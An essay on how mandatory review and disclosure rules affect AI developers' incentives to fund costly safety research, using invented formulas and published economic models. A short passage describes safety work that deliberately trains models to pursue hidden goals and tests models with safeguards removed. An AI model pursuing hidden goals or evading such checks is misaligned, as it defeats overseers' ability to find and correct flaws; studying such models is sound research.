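# How mandatory review affects developers' willingness to do costly safety research

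## Which reviews and which safety work are at issue

Mandatory review is a requirement, set by law or by a funder, that an outside or independent body examine a piece of work or a product before or after it goes ahead. Drug agencies review medicines, and hospital committees review experiments on patients. Development banks require an assessment of a dam's effects downstream before they lend money to build it. Legislators in the United States and elsewhere are now debating whether the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, should face similar review.

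Critics of review in any of these fields tend to say that it discourages good work along with bad. A review's deterrent effect, which some writers call a "chilling effect", is the worthwhile work that people drop, shrink or never propose because of the review. The complaint is most awkward when the lost work is safety research, because a rule meant to reduce hazards would then be reducing the effort to find them. The opposing argument is that a company that has to show a reviewer evidence of safety must first gather that evidence.

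### Four forms of review

Under prior approval, the work or the release may not start until the reviewer approves it. A building permit works this way, since a homeowner who wants to add a storey must wait for the town's consent, however long that takes. In November, Wilkins (2026) described an AI bill of this type in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary would decide what counts as advanced.

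Notification with a waiting period is less strict than prior approval. The developer gives notice and may proceed after a fixed time. Companies planning a large merger in the United States file a notice, wait (usually thirty days), and close the deal if the government has neither objected nor asked for more information. In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a similar bill for AI. The National Security Agency would have thirty days with a covered model, plus a possible thirty more, and according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* a company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. If the agency answered in time, however, release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations, which is close to prior approval.

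A periodic audit takes place while the work carries on. Many countries, for example, require a yearly roadworthiness test for older cars, and owners can keep driving unless the car fails. In its plan for regulating the AI industry, the developer Anthropic (2026) proposes something similar. Large developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models would publish an opinion of it.

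Compulsory disclosure is the loosest form of review considered here. As with the ingredients list on a packet of biscuits, nobody approves the contents, and checking is left to whoever reads the disclosure. It still counts as review because the law gives outsiders material they can check. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies largely on this form. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, while government bodies gain the power to verify what companies claim.

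For developers, these forms of review differ largely in what happens when the reviewer is slow. If a permit is required, a slow reviewer stops the work. Under a waiting period, the developer can proceed once the period ends, even if the review is unfinished. Audits and disclosure duties need not delay the work, though both still cost money and can produce embarrassing findings.

### Reviewing research and reviewing products

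In a hospital trial, the review covers the research itself. An ethics committee reads the plan before the first patient enrols. A four-month review delays the study by four months, and heavy enough paperwork may stop a busy doctor from ever proposing it.

Government review of an AI model before release applies to the product, so the company needs no permission to test the model beforehand. The review affects safety research indirectly, through what a finding does to the release. Discovering that a model can help someone grow a pathogen might cost the company months of sales, while a clean result might bring the release forward. Figures on how long ethics committees take to approve research are therefore of little use to a rule-maker considering pre-release tests of AI models, where the concern is whether companies still want to look for dangers.

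A review requirement meant for products can easily cover safety research by accident, and the permit bill would do so. If a company wanted to deliberately train a deceptive model to study deception, and the model was large enough to count as advanced, the bill as Wilkins describes it would not distinguish that project from building a product.

There is also a reasonable case for moving review earlier in development. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if dangerous properties arise in AI models, they are likely to arise during training, which comes before any release review and is also when much of the safety work happens. Some current proposals follow that logic. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, mentions one that would require three to nine months of public deployment before a company could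 use a model for internal research. He doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a lab's own tools. On a plain reading, "internal research" also includes safety research, so the rule would keep the newest model from the people responsible for finding its flaws.

### What counts as costly safety research

Costly safety research is work that aims to find or reduce a technology's hazards, takes a lot of money, staff time or computing power, and mostly benefits others. This excludes work such as stopping a customer-service chatbot from inventing refund policies, which may be expensive but pays for itself in sales, so a review is unlikely to deter a company from doing it. For an AI developer, four kinds of work fit the definition.

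Testing for dangerous capabilities means looking for the most harmful things a model can do. Anthropic's framework lists biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control over the system, and the automation of research that could speed up the other dangers. A multiple-choice exam on virology is cheap, but a serious test needs virologists or professional hackers, a realistic target, and often a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. That version needs strong security because it would be dangerous if stolen or leaked.

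Researchers also deliberately train flawed models, which use computing power but will never be sold. They might teach a model to pursue a hidden goal, then check whether the usual methods detect it and whether further training removes the flaw or only hides it. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

Interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model arrives at its output by studying its internal numbers. A student can do this on a small model using a single chip. Doing it on a model of commercial size requires recording and analysing far more activity, and a team of engineers to keep the tools running.

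In outside red-teaming, people who do not work for the company attack its models or its defences as an adversary would. Besides paying fees, the company must give these outsiders real access if they are to find anything. Lorica reports that Anthropic has begun giving researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of employees. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Anthropic planned to offer such evaluators desks in its offices, badges and company laptops.

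Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms do it. Even an experiment that needs its own training run at a hundredth of that size costs millions.

Most of the benefit of safety research goes to people other than the company that does it. If a company learns that its model could help a stranger culture a pathogen, and fixes it, the people protected are members of the public who paid nothing. If the company publishes its method, competitors can use it for free. Customers mostly cannot tell a thoroughly examined model from a lightly examined one, and a rival that skipped the study can release its model sooner. A disaster would hurt the company too, but it can lose no more than it is worth, and the harm may be greater than that. Lorica suggests that credible independent assessments could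 help corporate buyers compare models and help insurers assess risk, and to that extent safety work would start to earn money. Otherwise, a company will probably do less of this research than the public would want, even if no review is required.

### How review could cut this work, or add to it

Compliance cost is what the developer spends on staff time, documents, fees and audits to satisfy the review. In a specialised field, the staff time may matter more than the money, because the people who can explain a hazard to a regulator are often the ones who would otherwise be running the experiments. Badly drawn rules raise compliance cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if a law applies above some amount of training computation, companies will have a reason to keep their models just below that threshold, and regulators who suspect this will start auditing training practices, at substantial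 cost and with no matching gain in safety. They also ask whether computation spent on an experimental technique that fails should count. The same question arises for safety work, since the rule penalises extra training to make a model safer if that training counts towards the threshold.

Delay cost is the value the work loses while it waits for a decision. AI models go out of date quickly, so if a study of this spring's model gets permission in the autumn, the company may already have replaced that model.

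Companies also face uncertainty about the decision. A company that knows the standard can plan to meet it. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that, under the arrangements of late 2026, it is unclear which agency judges whether AI companies have kept their commitments, and that there are no thresholds for when a company has failed. Cato is a libertarian institute and would be wary of a clearer regime too. Still, its objection matters for safety research, because a company facing this uncertainty cannot tell whether a candid study of its own model will help or hurt its case.

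Compulsory disclosure can deter safety research in a different way. If the law requires a company to publish what it finds, or lets others use the findings against it, the company may prefer not to investigate. This is called information avoidance. It costs the company nothing and leaves little evidence.

But mandatory review can also encourage research, because reviewers demand evidence. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that favours stronger regulation, draws on the history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. Companies ran the trials because they could not sell drugs without the results. In a shorter paper from January 2024, the AI Now Institute (2024) concludes that the FDA model offers a lesson in designing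 regulation to produce information as well as safe products.

The history is persuasive evidence that mandatory review increases the amount of safety research, but it is less clear what kind of research would increase. A drug trial answers the agency's question about a substance with a stated use, whereas AI Now itself notes that nobody agrees on what would count as efficacy for AI. A company under review will produce the evidence its reviewer asks for. Open-ended work, such as interpretability, might grow alongside this evidence-gathering or lose staff to it.

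### A proponent and an opponent

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for compulsory review in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He acknowledges that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make the trade-offs well. For such reasons he thinks transparency rules were the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when a detailed law would have risked imposing pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. The evidence has since changed, above all with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed governments. He now wants the law to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block or reverse a release. That power would cover only the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, with protections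 against political favouritism. The company's draft bill narrows the grounds further. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

The rule would cover the company Amodei runs, which could bear the burden more easily than a newcomer. But the framework leaves out small firms, since it applies only to developers that exceed a computing threshold and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a research budget above $1 billion.

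In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accepts the concern about hacking but rejects mandatory pre-approval as the remedy. He argues that AI models resemble software, publishing or speech more than drugs, and that American law has long refused to make publishers ask permission. He contrasts AI development cycles of months with the five to nine years the Federal Aviation Administration takes to review the safety of a new aircraft. He also argues that requiring government consent to release models would make technical decisions political and lead companies to compete on their standing with regulators, while foreign developers would carry on regardless. He would rather give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models by agreement with their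 makers.

The aircraft comparison is overstated, since the Gottheimer bill allows at most sixty days. Castro's worry about politics is harder to dismiss, and a short deadline doesn't address it. He also points out that most major developers already take part in voluntary testing, so a mandate would add less if that testing continues. Gottheimer replies that nobody can count on it continuing. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he praised the cooperation that followed Mythos, warned that there are "bad actors out there", and said of government access that "while this process can't be bureaucratic, it shouldn't be optional".

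The debate is mainly about releases and investment. Castro says review would discourage experimentation but does not single out experiments on safety, and Amodei's concession about innovation is just as general. Whether a given rule would increase or reduce research into hazards is a separate question that depends on how the rule is written.

### What a rule-maker has to decide

A review could be triggered by a property of the model, by how somebody uses it, or by the company behind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour basing the trigger on the company, and their best evidence is OpenAI's o1, which gained much of its ability from longer "thinking" at the time of use. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the month in which California's governor vetoed a bill with a computing threshold. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1's smaller sibling, o1-mini, which outdid many frontier models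 at coding.

Someone then has to set the criteria, do the testing and pay for it. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts. He is wary of private testers modeled on credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave high ratings to risky ones before the financial crisis. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which uses independent standards to test how products fail. Anthropic suggests pooled funding and, in high-stakes cases, assigning evaluators at random so that companies cannot choose a lenient one.

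Even companies that want review disagree about whether the reviewer should be able to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the government could do so under Anthropic's proposal, but the evaluator in OpenAI's could not. It adds that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs to work, including the assessor institutions, does not yet exist.

Policymakers must also choose when to act. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed. Requiring disclosure is one way to act early, but policymakers must then decide how much of its findings a company has to reveal, and to whom.

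Last, the rule-maker must decide what a developer gets in return for looking hard for problems and reporting them honestly. One option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects someone from penalties or lawsuits if they meet stated conditions. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with a federal regime should not by itself shield a developer from liability under other laws.

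## Calculating what a review does to the return on a safety project

Before paying for a safety study, a developer has to guess whether it will be worth the money. Drug companies face a similar decision before a clinical trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a paper on how regulators should judge evidence from firms with a profit motive, notes that a trial typically costs millions of dollars and that the company decides whether to run one using information only it has, such as early results. A review changes several parts of this calculation, and a short formula makes them easier to see. The formula is an illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are invented.

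### The formula

Without a review, a study costs the developer C and has a probability p of producing a usable result, which would bring the developer a benefit B. The expected return is pB − C. If C is $2 million, B is $3 million and p is 0.8, the expected return is $0.4 million and the developer goes ahead. B includes only the developer's own gains, such as a more reliable product or fewer lawsuits, so a study that is very valuable to everyone else can still have a small expected return.

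Suppose the study needs prior approval, and the developer thinks it has a 90% chance (a = 0.9) of getting it. If refused, the developer keeps its $2 million but gets no result, so the whole return calculated so far is multiplied by a and falls to $0.36 million. The developer also pays an application cost, K, whether or not the study is approved. If K is $0.15 million, the return falls to $0.21 million.

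The result also loses value during the review. If it loses a share d of its original value each month and the review takes t months, the benefit shrinks to B(1 − dt). At 2% a month, a four-month review cuts the benefit from $3 million to $2.76 million and leaves a return of about $0.04 million.

Finally, the reviewer may give the developer something for a usable result, worth R. That could be money, or a quicker decision on a later product. The whole formula is then:

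a[p(B(1 − dt) + R) − C] − K

With no reward and a six-month review, the return is about −$50,000, so the developer drops the study. The study breaks even if the review takes a little under five months. A reward of about $70,000 would make the study worth doing even with a six-month review. The reviewer pays the reward only if it approves the study and the study works, which happens 72% of the time, so it expects to pay about $50,000. That is small if the result would be worth millions to other people.

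The break-even point depends heavily on d. If the result loses 5% of its value each month instead of 2%, the break-even review time is less than two months. AI developers replace their models quickly, so the higher figure may be more accurate for a study of one particular model. Records from development lending give some idea of t, the time reviewers actually take. Review can also reduce B, since a duty to publish the result could make a bad finding cost the developer more than a good one earns.

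The formula fits a research review, where the developer waits for permission and then spends C. In a product review, the developer has usually done the safety work before applying, so a refusal can waste the money spent on it. If the result is worthless after a refusal, C moves outside the bracket and the return becomes ap(B(1 − dt) + R) − C − K. With the same numbers and no reward, the developer barely breaks even on an instant review and loses about $0.16 million on a four-month one. An uncertain standard therefore reduces the return at the release stage by more than a 10% chance of refusal might suggest.

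### Fixed costs and delay

Most safety studies don't cost $2 million, so the table applies the same review to three studies that differ only in scale: the one above, one a tenth of the size (C = 0.2, B = 0.3) and one ten times larger (C = 20, B = 30). The figures are expected returns in millions of dollars, with no reward.

| Cost of the study | No review | Review, no wait | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
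|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.45 | 1.72 | 0.86 | −0.44 |

The application cost K is enough to make the cheapest study unprofitable. The study would have earned $40,000 and the application costs $150,000, so it would lose money even if approval were instant and certain. Delay matters much less. Each month costs the study about $4,000, so it would take almost three years of delay to equal the cost of the application.

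For the $20 million study, the cost of the application is negligible, but each month of review costs about $430,000. Delay therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss, and the study stops being worthwhile after about eight months of review. In general, the cheaper the study, the more fixed costs matter relative to delay. A regulator who shortens the queue but keeps the long form won't help a small team that wants to spend a few weeks probing a model, and simplifying the form won't help much with an experiment that needs its own training run.

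Fixed costs also fall unevenly across companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, acknowledges that smaller firms may not be able to afford an expensive approval process, and that firms with many past approvals tend to get quicker decisions and have to supply less evidence. Suppose an experienced firm proposing the $2 million study spends $50,000 on its application, waits three months and has a 95% chance of approval. Its return is about $190,000. A newcomer that spends $150,000, waits six months and has a 90% chance would lose $50,000 on the same study. *Certified Safe* argues that these burdens are easy to relieve and so aren't a serious objection. That may be right for small firms, but large developers also have small projects, and if each project needs its own application, they will drop the small ones first.

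### Research as persuasion

R was zero or small in the examples so far, but it is very large in drug regulation, where the reward for a good trial is permission to sell the drug. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) presents a mathematical model of this kind of research, in which a company pays for studies to persuade an evaluator to approve its product.

The product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The company values approval equally in both cases, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Research costs the company money for as long as it continues. Both sides see the results as they arrive and update a shared estimate of the chance that the product is good. If the estimate reaches the approval standard, the company stops and gets its approval. If it falls so low that more research is unlikely to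 earn back its cost, the company gives up.

If the estimate already meets the standard on the first day, the company applies at once and does no research. It pays for evidence only when the evaluator asks for more confidence than the company already has. This formalizes the AI Now Institute's point about the FDA and drug trials.

But a higher standard doesn't always produce more research. Say the estimate starts at 50% and the company gives up if it falls to 20%. The starting estimate already reflects what the company expects the evidence to show, so the possible end points have to average out at 50%. With a standard of 75%, the company therefore succeeds about 55% of the time. With a standard of 95%, it succeeds 40% of the time and has to pay for more research, so it will give up sooner, perhaps at 30%, which cuts its chance of success to about 31%. If the standard is high enough, the company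 won't start the research at all.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing power between the two sides, and match each to a period of American drug regulation:

- In the early twentieth century, a company decided when to stop its research and present the drug. A council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse it but couldn't demand more studies.
- After a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more evidence if it wasn't satisfied.
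- After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, amendments in 1962 allowed the FDA to set standards for each stage of testing in advance.

In the model, the 1938 arrangement is always worse than the 1962 one. An evaluator that can always ask for another study will keep asking, since it benefits from the information and the company pays for it. The company expects this and gives up sooner. If the evaluator can instead commit to a standard before the research begins, it does best by choosing a more lenient standard than it would otherwise insist on. The company then does more research before giving up, and both sides are better off. An AI reviewer with no published standard is closer to the 1938 arrangement than to the 1962 one, which gives some support to the Cato Institute's complaint that companies can't tell when they have failed.

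Whether the 1962 arrangement does better than the laissez-faire one depends on how expensive research is and how much delay matters. If research is free and delay doesn't matter, a committed evaluator makes no mistakes, while a company in control gets too many bad products approved. If research is expensive or delay matters, the ranking largely reverses. Companies then abandon too many good products under every arrangement, but fewer when they control the application themselves. I don't take this as a case for leaving AI developers alone, because the result depends on how much harm a bad product can do, and because the model leaves out the possibility that a company hides its results from the evaluator. In the same model, an evaluator that counts the cost of research as a loss to society may do better with a stricter standard, which discourages pointless testing of unpromising drugs.

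The evidence in that model is also public, whereas real companies know things their regulators don't. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* warns that a regulator who ignores the profit motive can be exploited. Suppose a useless drug has a one in twenty chance of passing its trial by luck, the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $500 million. A company that privately believes the drug is useless would still earn $15 million on average by testing it. A large reward for passing a safety test would encourage the same behaviour in AI developers, who could run the test on slightly different versions of a model until one passed. These repeated tests would look like more safety research, but nobody would learn much from them.

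### When a safety floor lowers safety

A safety floor is a legal minimum, with a penalty for any product below it. Two recent models give different results for what such a floor does when one company builds a general AI model and others adapt it for sale.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that develop an AI system in turn. A provider builds the AI model and brings its safety up to some level, and a specialist, such as a hospital software company, can then raise it further. The two companies share the revenue, which grows in proportion to the final level of safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

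If every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the two companies split revenue evenly, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level the provider supplies. The provider also does best by supplying 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each company earns a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the law now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The provider can now supply no safety of its own, because the specialist will raise the product to 0.49 by itself rather than lose the business. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and final safety drops to 0.49. Under the same formulas, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 becomes the new level of safety, so a floor can cut safety by nearly a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by carrying on as before. A floor above 0.50 raises safety.

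The revised version by Laufer and colleagues compares the provider's contribution to a base camp, which the provider can pitch lower on the mountain if the law obliges the specialist to reach a given height. Both versions also let the companies invest in the model's performance. The revision proves that backfiring still occurs in every such game with this type of cost where both companies would have invested something in safety and performance without the floor. It doesn't occur when the floor applies to the provider alone.

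Safety floors on both companies can leave everyone better off. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies couldn't have done this by agreement without a law to make the specialist's promise credible, because once the provider had paid for its 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25.

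For safety research, the provider's contribution matters more than the final score, because the provider is the company that can do the expensive work on the underlying model. In the even-split example, final safety falls by only 0.01, but the provider's contribution falls from 0.25 to nothing. With a floor of 0.6, final safety improves, so a regulator who tested finished products would record a success, even though the provider supplies only about 0.05. How far the provider's contribution falls depends on how the companies divide the revenue. In the original paper, they bargain over the split after the law takes effect. The provider then takes about 88% of the revenue but has to supply 0.245, almost as much as before, to keep the specialist from leaving the deal.

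### When a floor does no harm

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. His model has one provider and at least two competing firms that use its AI, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The firms bear the cost of accidents, for example when a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation. The provider does some safety training and then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms can do more training with their own data.

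In an invented example, a chatbot saves an agency $30,000 before the cost of accidents. Accidents cost the agency $100,000 divided by the number of units of safety training the chatbot has had, and each unit the agency adds costs it $1,000. The agency's costs are lowest when the chatbot has had ten units in total, with accidents costing $10,000. The agency therefore adds six units if the provider has supplied four, and seven if the provider has supplied three.

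A law requiring eight units changes nothing, since the agency gets to ten anyway. It doesn't make it easier for the provider to invest less, because the agency would always have made up the difference. But making up the difference costs the agency money, so it would pay a lower fee for a less safe model, which gives the provider a reason to keep investing. In Tsoy's results, a legal minimum above the agencies' own target raises total safety investment, and the provider invests at least as much as before.

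The exception is a floor so strict that companies leave. At twenty units, the agency in the example pays $16,000 for training and $5,000 for accidents, which leaves $9,000 of its $30,000 saving to share with the provider. At forty units, its costs rise to $38,500, more than it saves, so it gives up the chatbot. If enough agencies do the same, the provider may leave the market too, which would end its safety work.

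Tsoy also looks at other ways to increase investment. Larger fines for accidents raise the agencies' target but reduce everyone's profits, and subsidies raise investment at public expense. Moving part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider has no effect, because the provider charges it back through higher fees.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to the simplified costs in the earlier model and to its lack of direct competition and bargaining among the firms downstream. The costs alone explain why a weak floor is harmful in one model and harmless in the other. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue and costs more than the last, so the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever level it starts from. A floor forces the specialist to add more when the provider does less, and the provider takes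 advantage of this by doing less. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit costs the same and prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the agency stops at the same level of safety wherever it starts, and a floor below that level has no effect.

Which one applies depends on whether the companies downstream can, and would, make up for a provider's neglect. A travel agency can probably train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice. It can't do much about a model's knowledge of pathogens, and has little reason to try. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks for this kind of reason, and restricts his results to smaller errors that more training data reliably reduces. He also assumes that the new technology doesn't let one firm drive its competitors out of business. Laufer and colleagues combine every kind of hazard into a single number. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer wrote that their model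 doesn't measure the effect of any existing law, or determine whether policymakers should choose audits, liability or taxes.

For the dangers that worry governments most, then, the safer choice is to put a requirement on the provider, which raises or maintains safety in both models as long as the provider stays in the market. However, neither model includes the cost of proving compliance or of waiting. Tsoy assumes that audits enforce the rules perfectly, cost the companies nothing and don't change their incentives. In the travel agency example, the floor of eight units did no harm, and the chatbot left $14,000 for the agency and the provider to share. If the agency had to spend $15,000 on documents showing that it met the floor, it would drop the chatbot.

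## Deciding what developers must disclose about the hazards they find

A company that must publish whatever it finds about a hazard may prefer not to look. Economists have worked out when not looking benefits the company, and their results support disclosure rules more than they first appear to.

### Why companies test more when they can stay silent

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models many companies, each with a different product and no initial knowledge of how much harm it will do. Each company can pay to find out. It must publish whatever it learns if disclosure is mandatory, but can choose whether to publish if disclosure is voluntary. In the voluntary case, buyers who hear nothing can't tell whether the company never tested or got an unfavorable result.

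To illustrate the mechanism, suppose buyers will pay 100 for a product they know to be safe and 60 for one they know to be risky. Half of all products are risky, so buyers will pay 80 for an untested one. Half the companies can test their product at a cost of 5, and the rest cannot.

If the law compels disclosure, a company that tests will sell at 100 half the time and at 60 half the time. That averages 80, the same price it would have got without testing, so no company will spend the 5 to test.

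Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. Companies with good results publish them and sell at 100. Companies with bad results say nothing, and buyers can't tell them apart from companies that couldn't test. Of every four companies, two can't test, one has tested and found its product safe, and one has tested and found it risky. The three silent companies have products worth 80, 80 and 60, so buyers pay each of them about 73. A company that tests has an equal chance of selling at 100 or 73, for an average of about 87, compared with 73 if it doesn't test. The gain of about 13 exceeds the testing cost of 5, so every company that can test does.

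Staying silent is profitable only because some companies don't know the quality of their own products. Polinsky and Shavell contrast their model with the economist Sanford Grossman's 1981 model, in which every company does know. In Grossman's model, the best of the silent companies always gains by disclosing its quality, then the next best does, until only the worst have anything to hide. The same would happen in the example if buyers knew that every company could test at a cost of 5. Silent products would then sell at 60, and every company would test. Frontier AI looks more like this case, because everybody knows that the largest developers can afford to test. A careful customer could treat a missing section on hacking ability as bad news, but most customers probably don't read the documentation that closely.

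Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes the best use of whatever companies know, but companies have more reason to learn about hazards if they are allowed to stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for telling which effect is larger.

The example also makes compulsion look worse than it does in the full model, where buyers differ and the company can change its price. In a case from Polinsky and Shavell, nine in ten buyers value a product at 5 and the tenth values it at 7. The expected harm to each buyer is 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 otherwise, so it averages 4.4. A company that hasn't tested charges 0.6 and sells to everyone. After a good test it charges 1 and still sells to everyone. After a bad test, which it must publish, it charges 1 and sells only to the buyers who value the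 product at 7. Testing raises its average revenue per potential buyer from 0.60 to 0.82. So testing is still worth something to the company under compulsion, but usually too little. With a linear demand curve, the company gets only half of what the information is worth to society.

### When the company can repair the fault

The example so far assumes that a company can only publish or hide a fault it finds, but much safety research also lets the company fix the fault. Suppose repair makes a risky product safe. Under compulsory disclosure, a company that tests then earns 100 if the product is safe and 100 minus the cost of repair if it isn't. If repair costs 10, the company earns 95 on average, or 90 after paying for the test, compared with 80 if it doesn't test. Testing pays whenever repair costs less than 30.

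Being able to stay silent now has a different effect. A company that finds a fault can repair it and sell the product at 100, or stay silent and sell the faulty product at whatever price buyers pay when a company discloses nothing. The table compares the two rules for companies that can test.

| Cost of repair | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | They test and repair every fault | They test and repair every fault |
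| 25 | They test and repair every fault | They test and repair about a third of the faults |
| 28 | They test and repair every fault | They test and repair none |
| 35 | They don't test | They test and repair none |

When repair costs 28, a company that fixes its fault keeps 72 but would earn 73 by staying silent, so it knowingly sells the hazardous product. When repair costs 25, some companies repair and others stay silent. Each repair removes a faulty product from the silent group, which raises the price of the products left in it until the remaining companies prefer silence. Compulsory disclosure leaves no more faults in place than voluntary disclosure in any row. In the last row, voluntary disclosure produces more knowledge and buyers learn which products are safe, but the risky ones are not repaired.

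That comparison assumes that publishing a fault costs the company nothing beyond the repair. If publication also leads to lawsuits or a delayed release, even after a repair, testing is worthwhile only if the repair and those extra costs total less than 30. A fault that costs 10 to repair isn't worth looking for if disclosing it costs another 25. Rule-makers usually can't make repairs cheaper, but they can change how much disclosure costs.

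### Negligence and strict liability

If courts make companies pay for harm, the effect of a disclosure rule depends on how they do it. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law expects. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, every company takes exactly the expected care because that is cheaper than paying damages. No company pays damages, so disclosure matters as much as it would without liability. Care here means care in making the product, which the company chooses before testing, and does not include a duty to warn.

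Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers expect compensation, so they stop caring about test results. In the example, the gap of 40 between the two prices is the expected harm from a risky product. If the company has to cover that harm, buyers will pay 100 for either product, and the company is left with 60 from a risky one whether or not the risk is known. Publishing test results doesn't change the company's profit, so the two disclosure rules become equivalent. The company still has a reason to test if it can repair the product, and testing is profitable if it costs less than the same figure of 30. Polinsky and Shavell add that where customers can protect themselves, such as by taking a drug with meals, a strictly liable company would want to publish even bad results.

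Strict liability may therefore avoid this problem for ordinary accidents. But it depends on the company being able to pay and on victims being able to trace the harm to the company, and neither is likely if a stranger uses a model to start an epidemic.

### What the model leaves out

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the buyers are the ones a product might hurt, so they pay less for a risky one. They don't have this reason to pay more for safety when the danger is to other people. If safe and risky products sell at the same price, developers earn nothing from testing under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure, so letting them stay silent doesn't encourage research. The argument for voluntary disclosure is therefore weakest for the hazards to third parties that most concern governments.

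Regulators would struggle to fix this by requiring the tests as well as the results. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that if a government could perfectly regulate how much companies find out, it should make them disclose everything, but they point out that regulators know too little to do this well. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test against a flame for thirty minutes but not longer. A reviewer who specified tests for AI models would have the same problem much sooner, because new models keep acquiring abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

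Finally, a company in the model that pays for research learns the exact truth and can prove it to buyers. Real companies choose how to study a hazard, and they can use that choice to influence the findings. O'Connor (2026) writes in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* that newly released court documents contain explicit plans by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to "design bias" studies of social media in this way. A company that does this can comply fully with a disclosure rule and still reveal very little.

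### Meta's research in court

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies are never found negligent, but in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. Jurors voted 10–2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under state consumer protection law. That jury found that Meta had misled the public about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to Batt's *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* (2026). Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and YouTube said it would appeal the Los Angeles one.

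TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that the evidence included Meta's own research. Jurors saw surveys by Meta's staff in which many teenage Instagram users described unwanted sexual advances. They also saw a study, which Meta later halted, suggesting that people who used Facebook less felt less depressed and anxious. Meta's lawyers said that some of the research was out of date and taken out of context, according to JawaPos' *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026). In CNBC's *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) concluded that the researchers' work "can become a liability". The worry is that AI companies will do less research as a result.

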